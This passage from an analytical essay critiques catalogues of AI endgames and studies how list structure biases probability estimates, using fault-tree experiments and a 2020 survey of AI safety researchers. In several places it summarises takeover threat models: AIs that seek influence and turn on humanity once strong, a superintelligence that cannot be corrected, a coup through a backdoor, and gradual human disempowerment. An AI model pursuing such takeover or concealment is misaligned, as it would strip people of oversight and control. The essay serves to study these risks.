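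Herrington's tree has entries of this kind. Its twelve leaves cover the 2,048 possible combinations of answers very unevenly. If the first question is about catastrophe and the second is about superintelligence, the order in which he defines them, then a single answer puts 1,024 combinations under Major Catastrophe. No ASI covers another 512, and the ten leaves that involve superintelligence share the last 512.

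Most of the combinations inside No ASI don't make sense, but at least three of the remaining questions still apply there: whether most people would rather be alive than dead, whether they live better than people did in 2025, and whether society values the welfare of animals. The tree omits all three from that branch.

The resulting leaf includes three very different scenarios from Tegmark, as Conn summarises them: the surveillance state, the return to pre-technological life and the egalitarian utopia. Herrington ranks this leaf third best of the twelve. He pictures a humanity that collectively chooses not to build superintelligence, or cannot, and continues to benefit from lesser AIs. This fits the egalitarian utopia fairly well, but not the surveillance state, where the choice is hardly collective, or the return to pre-technological life, where there are no lesser AIs. Herrington defined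 the leaf by the absence of superintelligence, which covers all three scenarios, but ranked it by imagining one of the better ones.

The third-best leaf even includes a world in which AIs take over the planet but miss Herrington's threshold for superintelligence on a single task, because nobody in that world has built a superintelligence. Similarly, Tegmark's Self-destruction, in which humanity dies out through something like nuclear war, meets the definition of Major Catastrophe, because nobody is left to recover today's technology. Herrington ranks Major Catastrophe ninth, one place above "Everyone dies", which covers only deaths that follow an AI takeover.

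None of this makes the tree incomplete. It also does little harm if the aim is to find new threats from superintelligence, since most of the questions are about those. It does more harm to the ranking, because each rank applies to everything in its cell. One commenter suspected that most readers of the flowchart would seriously underestimate how broad its categories are.

A partition can also become obsolete while still covering every case. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the example of human origins. Logically, humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. As genetic data accumulated, researchers stopped arguing over these options and began to compare theories that assign different amounts of ancestry to different archaic populations. The four options are still exhaustive, but they no longer separate the theories researchers want to compare.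 Dividing futures into "AI takeover" and "no AI takeover" could become obsolete in the same way if control passes to machines gradually.

### A list that rests on mathematics

Impagliazzo's five worlds, on which Aaronson and Barak modelled theirs, are complete in a stronger sense. They come from four questions about problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Are any of these problems hard to solve? Are hard ones easy to find? Can someone create a hard problem while knowing its answer? This requires a "one-way function", which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Can two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel, as in public-key cryptography?

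| World | Hard problems exist | Hard problems are easy to find | Someone can pose one and know the answer | Strangers can agree on a secret in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | No | No | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* illustrates the worlds with a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting problems Gauss cannot solve. In Heuristica, the teacher might need a week to find a problem that would occupy Gauss for more than a day. In Pessiland, he can easily find problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot solve them either. In Minicrypt, he can set Gauss such problems and know the answers himself.

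Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, but the table has only five. The other eleven are contradictory, since a yes in any column forces a yes in every column to its left. For example, strangers cannot agree on a secret in public unless one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo's list is short because the missing combinations are mathematically impossible, whereas Herrington's is short mainly because he merged combinations.

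Aaronson and Barak cite Impagliazzo's paper as a precedent for not trying to be exhaustive, but he was more ambitious than they suggest. He wrote that his conditions "basically cover all eventualities", though he called this an informal statement that was truer of some worlds than of others. His caveats show that vague terms and change over time cause problems even for a list of mathematical possibilities. He left open what kind of computer he meant, including whether it was quantum, and ignored the question of how slow an algorithm can be before it stops being practical. He also set aside algorithms that are fast for some input sizes and not for others, which would move people "from world to world as technology advanced".

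The caveat about quantum computers mattered. Impagliazzo had written that in Algorithmica people could break any code as easily as they could develop it, although he said quantum effects might help to identify people. In *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica*, Kretschmer, Qian and colleagues (2022) constructed a setting in which Algorithmica's defining condition holds but there are quantum states that only look random, which is enough for some kinds of cryptography. Their setting includes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly, so they did not show that the real world is like this. But Impagliazzo had himself used oracles as his standard for whether a world is possible.

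Cryptographers use the name "Microcrypt" for worlds that have quantum cryptography but lack one-way functions. According to *The power of a single Haar random state* (2024), Tomoyuki Morimae coined the term as an addition to Impagliazzo's five worlds. In *Instantiating Microcrypt*, Carrasco, Eisert and colleagues (2026) divide it further into Quantumania, Countcrypt and Nanocrypt, according to how powerful quantum computers would have to be to break the cryptography. They also proved that one set of assumptions, which earlier work had proposed as a foundation for Microcrypt, would imply that one-way functions exist, so those assumptions cannot hold in Microcrypt.

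Strictly speaking, the original list of five worlds already covers Microcrypt, because any world without one-way functions is Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland. But the list does not separate the versions of those three worlds in which people can keep secrets from the versions in which they cannot.

### Four kinds of existential threat

Convergence Analysis divides "threat models", descriptions of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, into four categories. Intentional threats involve people who misuse AI to cause a catastrophe or lock in a dystopia. Structural threats come from competition, such as an arms race, that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. Accidental threats are sudden and unintended. Agential threats come from AIs whose goals differ from those of their operators. Convergence Analysis says that this taxonomy "likely includes all plausible threat models",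 but it doesn't support the claim with a tree or a proof. It calls its list of strategic parameters, by contrast, "by no means exhaustive".

The four definitions leave a gap. A world government with no rivals could deliberate for decades, adopt a badly mistaken moral view in good faith, and use obedient AIs to make it permanent. This outcome fits none of the definitions, because nobody misuses AI to do harm, no competition forces the decision, the catastrophe is not sudden, and the AIs pursue their operators' goals. Convergence Analysis could close the gap by counting every unintended catastrophe as accidental, but that category would then be a catch-all that groups slow moral error with the sudden failure of a power grid.

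The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. Convergence Analysis places the danger of an AI with the wrong goals under agential threats, but it reports that a review by Vold and Harris describes the "control problem", which is much the same danger, as accidental. Two analysts could agree that the four categories cover all threats and still disagree about which category contains the threat that worries them most.

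The word "plausible" limits the claim further. A far-fetched threat doesn't count as a counterexample, and nobody can judge the plausibility of a threat that nobody has thought of. The claim is therefore best read as covering only the threats people have already described. Read that way, it may well be nearly right, and it is useful because most discussions cover only some of the four categories and many cover only agential threats.

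### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A list of futures is logically complete if every possible future has a category. It is complete relative to what people can now conceive if every future anyone has described has a category that suits it. Neither kind of completeness guarantees that the list includes what will matter.

*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, studies this problem, which it calls limited awareness. In one example, a conservationist in Australia is deciding whether to release a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not. These cover every case, but she hasn't considered that the moth might also eat native plants. The example is based on a real release in the 1920s, when the moth did eradicate the cactus. Other such introductions in Australia ended badly.

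They distinguish two ways in which awareness grows, refinement and expansion. Suppose someone is choosing between renting and buying a home, and expects the landlord either to raise the rent or not. Realising that interest rates may change is refinement, because it splits each possibility under buying in two. Realising that the landlord may sell the flat, making it unavailable at any rent, is expansion, because this possibility lies outside all the old ones.

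In a tree of yes-or-no questions, every discovery is a refinement, because any new future already has a place under some "no". But refinement can overturn a decision as easily as expansion can. If the conservationist splits "the moth eats the cactus" according to what else the moth eats, releasing it may turn out to be a mistake. In discussing practical planning methods, Steele and Stefánsson suggest a more demanding aim, that later discoveries should only refine the listed possibilities, without much changing how likely or how good each one seems relative to the others. By that standard, No ASI is a poor category, because someone who learns that it includes the surveillance state has reason to change its rank.

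The obvious safeguard is to add a residual class, "everything else", but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a class that covers every remaining possibility. To define it, a person would need some grasp of the set of all possibilities, which someone with limited awareness lacks. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest class, which stands for possibilities that the person suspects are missing but cannot specify.

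de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the residual class. Her opponents argue that nobody can give it a sensible probability, because it has no content that could be compared with the evidence. She replies with the case of a wrapped book. The recipient has heard of novels and poetry collections but not of short stories, and knows that the giver loves experimental literature. That is a good reason to think the book is probably something other than a novel or a collection of poems, even though the recipient cannot say what. She adds that plenty of ordinary hypotheses are just as opaque. Someone with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

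De Canson's reply succeeds for probabilities. Readers of AI catalogues have the same kind of evidence as the recipient of the book. Herrington and the compiler of *60+ Possible Futures* both found futures they had overlooked, so there are probably more to find. But assigning a probability to "something else" doesn't show anyone how to prepare for it. It also doesn't help the conservationist, whose two possibilities already add up to 100%.

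The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that lists of possibilities are normally incomplete. Scientists often establish a theory by eliminating its rivals. In the episodes Stanford studied, they were confident they had considered every plausible rival, but later scientists came to prefer a theory their predecessors had never conceived. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals that fit the evidence equally well, and that people should use the current theories without believing them.

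*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* expresses the argument in probabilities. Let *b* be the probability of the best available theory and *c* the probability that all the available theories are false. If evidence eliminates every other named theory and has no bearing on the unnamed ones, the best theory's probability becomes *b*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are both 30%, eliminating the named rivals raises the best theory's probability to only 30/60, or 50%. If *c* is 10% instead, it rises to 75%. The same calculation applies to a catalogue of endgames, so someone who rules out every listed future but one has shown very little until they say how probable they think the unlisted futures are.

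The same paper disputes Stanford's conclusion, arguing that the historical record shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that alternatives exist in any particular field today. Researchers could gather evidence that a field has none left if its theories stayed stable for a long time while well-funded people tried hard to think of others. This might take generations, which explains the title, since the masons who begin a cathedral know that they will not see it finished.

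Catalogues of AI endgames have nothing like this record. The best-known ones are less than ten years old, few people have searched systematically for counterexamples, and commenters with no special preparation have found cases that fit badly. The paper tentatively defends leaving scientists some freedom in how likely they think it is that all their theories are false. It allows that this freedom may have limits, such as a rule against treating either answer as certain. For a catalogue of futures, that rule would exclude giving the residual class a probability of zero but permit almost any other estimate, so much depends on how well people estimate that probability.

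## How people judge the possibilities a list leaves out

Psychologists have measured how well people estimate the share of cases that fall outside a list. They mostly used lists of car faults because researchers can write a fairly full list of those, unlike endgames, then delete part of it and see whether people notice.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), studied the diagrams engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail. Their tree listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

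Other participants saw a pruned tree with three branches missing. It still had "all other problems", so they could answer correctly by assigning the missing cases to that branch. Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5% of failures, the ignition for 14.4%, mischief for 5.1% and all other problems for 7.8%. With the first three branches gone, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. A second pruned tree and a test on professional mechanics gave similar results.

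| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did better than the students, but even they gave the last branch only about half of what it needed to match the estimates of people who saw the full tree. The rest went to the branches still shown. For example, students blamed the battery for 26.4% of failures in the full tree and 43.2% in the first pruned one. The experiment shows that estimates depend heavily on the list. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth about cars, because it compared their estimates with each other, not with repair records.

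This error makes arguments by elimination look stronger than they are. Students who saw the first pruned tree gave the last branch about 30% of its proper share. Someone who underestimated unlisted futures to the same degree would give them a 10% probability when they deserved 30%. In the earlier calculation, the leading future started at 30%. Once its named rivals are ruled out, this mistake makes it look 75% likely, when the correct figure is 50%.

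Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the participants' error and found that availability and ambiguity contributed to it but credibility did not. Availability means that causes missing from the page do not come to mind. Ambiguity means that people stretch the listed branches to cover causes that belong elsewhere, for example by counting a broken ignition switch as a starting-system fault. Credibility means that people trust the tree, and could reasonably assume that an expert who drew it would include the main causes and leave out only minor ones. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation by varying how believable the tree's cover story was.

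*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Expertise probably helps less with AI endgames, because nobody has seen one, whereas mechanics have seen many cars that would not start.

### The pull towards equal shares

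Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that availability and ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People's estimates therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence. This would help to explain the results for the pruned trees, where "all other problems" was one of four branches and so would start at 25%, however many causes it covered. All three groups put it below 25%. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two, as the theory would predict.

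In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities.

Wording alone can change how people divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so an equal split gives Sunday a probability of 1/2. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so an equal split gives it 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this effect in 2003, including when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, participants gave the candidate a median 40% chance of getting a job when the question used the first kind of wording and 23% when it used the second.

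In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, after registering their methods in advance. They found most of the same effects, including the one about the job candidate, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for one of the original questions or for the study in which people chose between bets. There is therefore better evidence that a list changes the probabilities people state than that it changes what they do.

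People also tend to divide probability equally among the possibilities that remain after they cross some off. *Partition–Edit–Count* (Fox and Levav, 2004) gives the example of a university department that is interviewing three candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, with no idea beforehand who is strongest. After two interviews, it judges Ames better than Clark. The chance that Ames is the strongest is now 2/3, because this rules out three of the six equally likely rankings, and Ames comes first in two of the three that remain. But it is tempting to just cross off Clark and give Ames and Boyd a half each.

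Fox and Levav tested how people reason about such cases with a card game played by 104 visitors to a student centre. The experimenter dealt two of five cards to the visitor and kept three. Whoever held the ace at the end won, so the experimenter had a 3/5 chance. He then looked at his own hand and turned up zero, one or two cards that were not the ace. This didn't change the odds, because he could always find two such cards. But the visitors' median estimate of the experimenter's chance was 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two. People get these answers if they cross off the visible cards and treat each remaining card as equally likely to be the ace.

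In a second version with 126 people, the experimenter either turned two cards face up or only pointed to them and said they were not the ace. When he turned them up, 66% of people gave the wrong answer of 1/3 and 8% gave the right one. When he only pointed, 48% answered 1/3 and 26% answered correctly. Both groups had the same information, but it was easier to forget the cards that were face up.

A reader of *Five Worlds of AI* can make the same mistake. Suppose rapid progress persuades someone to rule out AI-Fizzle, and they raise the probability of each of the other four worlds from 20% to 25%. The four should not all rise equally, because the same progress probably also favours Singularia and Paperclipalypse, where AIs improve themselves, over the two worlds where AI remains a tool.

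### Equal shares in the AI catalogues

If someone who knew nothing about AI gave every entry in a catalogue the same probability, their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity would depend on which catalogue they read. It would be 1 in 5 under *Five Worlds of AI*, where Paperclipalypse is one of five entries, and 1 in 12 under Tegmark's list, where the corresponding entry is Conquerors. The table shows the shares for extinction and for futures without superintelligence.

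| Catalogue | AI wipes out humanity | Nobody builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The two-way view | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Aaronson and Barak | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | 8 of 73 (11%) | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| Tegmark | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Herrington | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

(For *60+ Possible Futures*, the first column counts every future in which humanity dies out after AGI arrives, and the second counts futures without AGI. Adding Tegmark's Descendants, in which AIs gently replace people, would double his figure in the first column.)

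These percentages are anchors, the numbers a reader's estimate is likely to start from, and don't measure the real chance of any outcome. They differ because the authors divided the future differently, and the authors had no reason to make their entries equally likely. For instance, ten of Herrington's twelve cells involve superintelligence, and the other two are No ASI and Major Catastrophe.

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat the answer that a person gives as a weighted average of what they really believe and various anchors. With the equal share as the only anchor, the model is

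*r* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*/*n*

where *r* is the reported probability, *p* is the person's underlying belief, *n* is the number of entries and *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Take a reader who really believes that there is a 2% chance of AI killing everyone, and suppose that *w* is 0.3. With five entries the reader reports 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. With twelve entries the reader reports 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 8.3% = 3.9%. The longer list nearly halves the answer without changing the belief. Unlikely events suffer most, because their true probability is furthest below an equal share, and many of the endgames that people argue about are ones they consider unlikely.

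In the Metaculus question about the five worlds, forecasters choose among five entries, so the anchor is an equal split of 20% each. The figures quoted earlier for Futurama, AI-Dystopia and Singularia are all within ten percentage points of that. The model would predict this, but forecasters who were simply unsure could give the same figures. One set of answers to one list is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

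### What AI safety researchers put under "other"

A survey that includes an explicit "other" option is a better test. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, carried out in August 2020 and published in 2021, was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five described scenarios and "other scenarios".

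Three of the five were takeovers by AI. In the first, called "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they turn on humanity once they are strong enough. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence over the future. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

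| Answer | Average probability | Equal share of six options |
|---|---|---|
| The three takeover scenarios together | 49% | 50% |
| War and misuse together | 26% | 33% |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 17% |

The total for takeover is almost exactly what it would be if all six options had equal shares. Much of this evenness comes from averaging the answers of researchers who disagree. Nearly two thirds of them gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every option got 70% or more from at least one researcher.

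The survey cannot show how much of the rest comes from the list, because everyone answered the same one. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of the researchers a version with the three takeovers merged into one option. An equal split across the options would then give takeover 25% instead of 50%. If that group's average was also well below 49%, the original figure would partly reflect the number of takeover scenarios on the form.

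"Other scenarios" got a larger share than any single named scenario, so these researchers did not ignore what the list left out. The respondents who described what they had in mind mostly named scenarios with no public write-up. But at least a few described variations on the three takeovers, so part of the 25% for "other scenarios" belonged with the 49% for the takeovers. Russo and Kolzow found the same ambiguity in the car experiment, except that people there read the named branches too broadly, while some people here read them too narrowly.

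The survey's organisers acknowledged that the options overlapped and advised readers to treat the results with caution. They also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" broadly enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, and could not tell whether respondents had read the definition that way. Respondents' confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0, for random answers, to 6, for being as sure as one is about the odds on a fair die.

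The results also give a rough idea of how large the residual on an older list should have been. Apart from the Superintelligence scenario, almost all of the scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. The researchers gave Superintelligence an average of 16%, so respondents to a 2015 survey that offered only that scenario and "other" would have had to put 84% on "other" to match them. The 2020 researchers may have been wrong, but 69% of them said they had lowered their estimate for Superintelligence since entering the field. Some of that fall may reflect the addition of rival scenarios, which would be an example of the problem of unconceived alternatives over about five years.

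Estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe are now better known than breakdowns of this kind. According to Globaia, the median AI researcher's estimate doubled to 10% between surveys in 2023 and 2024. An overall estimate doesn't depend on a list of scenarios, but it does depend on what counts as catastrophe. Globaia finds that people who state a "p(doom)" are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. A person could give a different answer to each without contradicting themselves.

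### Counting imagined futures

Globaia also draws a conclusion from the number of entries in its own catalogue, writing beside its graph of 26 futures that the clustering "reveals something: most scenarios involve surrendering control". This may accurately describe the graph, but readers can easily take it as a finding about the future, especially as the page's summary calls the futures "plausible" and repeats the point under the heading "What it means".

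The number of futures people can imagine is not evidence of how likely those futures are. Readers can add eight routes to an AI takeover to the 26 futures in Globaia's graph, which brings the total to 34. Suppose that 14 of the original 26, the smallest possible majority, involve surrendering control. Adding the eight takeovers raises that share from 54% to 65% (22 of 34), but it doesn't make surrendering control any more likely.

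An author can lower the share just as easily by merging entries. AI rules the world in four of Tegmark's twelve scenarios: Benevolent dictator, Protector god, Zookeeper and Conquerors. Merging them into a single "AI rules" entry would reduce their share of the list from a third to one in nine.

There are also reasons to expect writers to think of more futures in which people lose control than in which they keep it. If people lose control, each answer to who or what takes over and how it treats people can become a new entry. Stories also tend to be about losing control, because a novel in which sensible institutions keep a useful machine in check would be hard to sell. This could affect lists such as Globaia's, which pairs each future with a story that it echoes.

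A better argument from numbers is that if there are many independent ways to lose control, the total risk could be large even if each has only a small but real chance of happening. With eight independent routes at 2% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 15%. But if each route had only a 0.01% chance, the threshold for inclusion in *60+ Possible Futures*, the total would be about 0.08%. The argument therefore depends on evidence of how probable each route is and whether the routes are independent, which a graph of possible futures doesn't provide.

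### What reduces the error

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all category for missing futures. This is not enough by itself, since every tree in the car experiment had one. How the question is asked may matter more. If "none of these" is a sixth entry beside the five worlds, dividing the probability equally gives it 17%, but it gets 50% if the first question is whether the future will resemble any of the five. A reader who gives it 15% in one version and 40% in the other has learned that they have no settled view, which is worth knowing before they rely on an argument by elimination.

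People can express such doubt by giving a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that their lower and upper estimates also shifted with the number of possibilities.

A more promising remedy is to divide the same futures in several ways and compare the answers. In the example above, the reader reported a 7.4% chance of AI killing everyone with five entries and 3.9% with twelve. Under the model, the underlying belief is the same in both cases, so the gap of 3.5 percentage points must equal *w* × (1/5 − 1/12). This gives *w* = 0.3, and putting that into the formula recovers the original belief of 2%. Preliminary experiments with a related correction have reduced partition dependence. Real answers are noisier, and the strength of the pull may vary between lists. Prava and colleagues also include a pull towards a person's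 earlier answers, so somebody who has just worked through the five worlds will probably carry those numbers over to the twelve. Giving the lists to different people avoids this, but then the analyst can correct only the group's average.

The other approach is to make the list more complete. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, systematically reviews published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and invites researchers to send in any it missed. A submission must be publicly accessible, with an identifiable author and a stable address. These requirements exclude scenarios that researchers have thought of but never published, and most of the people who explained their "other" in the 2020 survey had such scenarios in mind.

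## Assumptions the catalogues share and futures they miss

Adding entries to a catalogue does little good if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Most catalogues of AI endgames assume that the world settles into a lasting state, that humanity and AI each act as a unit, that superintelligence arrives as a single event, that an outcome's label is enough to tell how good it is, and that human welfare is what counts. Each assumption can be defended, but each also leaves out futures that people may have reason to hope for or prevent.

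### The world settles down

An endgame lasts by definition, so anyone who lists endgames assumes that the world will settle into one. The best reason to expect this is Herrington's argument that science will approach its limits and that a ruling superintelligence would probably keep its values. But he also notes that technological progress has so far made people's circumstances change faster, and that simple extrapolation suggests superintelligence would speed this up again.

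An AI's values might also change. If it stored its goals separately from its knowledge, learning new facts would not alter them. But human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience can change. An AI whose values worked like that could govern quite differently after a thousand years in power. Even a proponent of "lock-in", the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that the essay series' main discussion of it is "pretty hand-wavy".

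When a commenter questioned the stability of two of his outcomes, Herrington replied that it would be interesting to analyse how long, say, an AI dictatorship would last. One way to start is with past civilisations. Anders Sandberg, who studies very long-range futures, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they seem to have a half-life, because their risk of collapse does not increase with age. A regime with a half-life of 300 years has an even chance of lasting 300 years and a 10% chance of lasting 1,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, it would need a half-life of about 2,000 years. A superintelligent ruler whose values did not change might achieve that.

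### Humanity and AI each act as one

Some entries in the catalogues treat a whole population, of machines or people, as a single decision-maker. In Tegmark's Conquerors, as Conn summarises it, AI takes control and decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In Herrington's No ASI, humanity collectively chooses not to build superintelligence. Other entries avoid this, such as Tegmark's Libertarian utopia, which has many superintelligences, and Herrington's Decentralised ASI.

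The best argument for a single actor comes from the dominance doctrine, one of three into which Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion. The others are the extinction and replacement doctrines. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, which would widen even a small lead. They think the leader could then develop weapons that cheaply neutralise every rival's defences, and could force all other AI programmes to stop.

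This requires more than fast growth. If two rivals both double the power of their AI every three months, one that starts three months ahead stays twice as powerful. To become ten times as powerful, it must double faster than its rival, for example because its better AI also does better research. The winner of the race might not be a united actor, either. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow the government in a "snap coup", perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer had inserted.

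The public may also split. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, opposed by "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. Asking whether "humanity" keeps control makes little sense in such a world, because each side would see the other's victory as a loss of control.

### Superintelligence arrives as a single event

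Tegmark and Herrington both sort futures by whether superintelligence exists, which suggests a clear before and after. Supporters of the extinction doctrine have the strongest reason to believe in such a divide. They think that once someone switches on a superintelligence without having solved alignment, nobody will be able to regain control of it or change its goals. If they are right, people can prevent disaster only before it is switched on.

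However, power may pass to AI well before AI meets a definition of superintelligence. By Herrington's threshold, AI could run most companies and ministries for years without counting as superintelligent if a few people could still beat it at one obscure task.

Society may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect superintelligence. This resembles a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But fear of superintelligence may instead lead people to stop it from being built, and the most important event could then be the social reaction itself.

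Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect no dividing event. Their predictions range from partial automation of work to an economy in which people are only owners and consumers. Amadori and colleagues say that some essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic represent this doctrine, even though both men predict dramatic progress in AI.

Most lists of endgames have little room for these experts' view. Aaronson and Barak's list accommodates it best, since AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia are all consistent with it. None of Tegmark's four scenarios without superintelligence is a market economy with very good software. Herrington would put the cautious versions of the view under No ASI and the bolder ones under whichever superintelligence outcome fitted best.

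This omission matters because people who hold the doctrine disagree about things governments can influence, such as unemployment and the concentration of wealth. One example is the "intelligence curse", the worry that states which get their income from machines will neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Herrington could cover these disagreements without a new axis by asking of No ASI the questions he already asks elsewhere about who controls AI and whether people live better than today. He should not add the three doctrines as cells, because they are sets of beliefs and many experts hold parts of more than one.

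### A label settles the value

Tegmark calls two of his scenarios utopias and a third a benevolent dictatorship, and Herrington ranks his outcomes from best to worst. Such labels work well at the extremes, since nobody needs more detail to want to avoid a world in which an AI maximises human suffering.

Between the extremes, knowing a future's label leaves much about it uncertain. Aaronson and Barak accept that one future could be both Futurama and AI-Dystopia, so two people could agree on every fact about 2100 and still put it in different cells. This is less of a problem for Herrington, who defines most of his cells by facts, but he expects worlds in different cells to overlap in moral value. A world from his fifth-ranked class, run by generous creators of superintelligence, might be better than one from his second-ranked class in which everybody has a superintelligence and many people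 misuse it.

Describing each future in neutral terms and letting readers judge it would help more than adding cells, which would not solve the problem. Readers could then tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about what is good.

### Human welfare is the measure

Most of the attributes Tegmark uses to compare his scenarios are about humans. A focus on humans is practical because most readers care about human welfare and have some idea how to judge it, whereas there is no agreed test for whether an AI can suffer.

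But leaving other beings out can change how good a future seems. In Futurama, only a few fringe thinkers treat AI systems as sentient. Aaronson and Barak include this as a detail of how people see the technology, but if those thinkers are right, the good version of the AI revolution depends on the labour of vast numbers of beings whose welfare almost nobody considers.

Herrington asks about animals and possibly sentient AIs only in his last question, which separates ASI Eutopia from Semi-Aligned ASI. The factory farms that count against Semi-Aligned ASI may also continue under Decentralised ASI, which he ranks two places higher without asking about animals or AIs. The welfare of other beings needs its own axis, since people could treat animals and AIs well or badly in almost any future in which people survive.

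The same test works for other missing futures. The author can add a cell for a future that is an alternative to those already on the list, but needs a new axis for one that could be combined with many of them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the world without any AI trying to seize it. It first explains why economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do.

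If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. Companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge will lose out to those that don't. The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income, citizens will depend on the state for their money, but the state will no longer need their taxes.

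Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if each AI does what its user asked.

Jedlička objects that this account leaves out most of what people do when technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise than those workers were. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down.

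That is partly unfair, since they discuss regulation and redistribution and argue that both can backfire. They also explain that revolt might fail because a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress it. But Jedlička is right that they say little about the struggle itself, which could begin long before a state had such weapons. The historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Still, the examples make a smooth decline seem less likely and add several futures to the list, including a successful revolt, a failed one that entrenches the existing order, and a long conflict.

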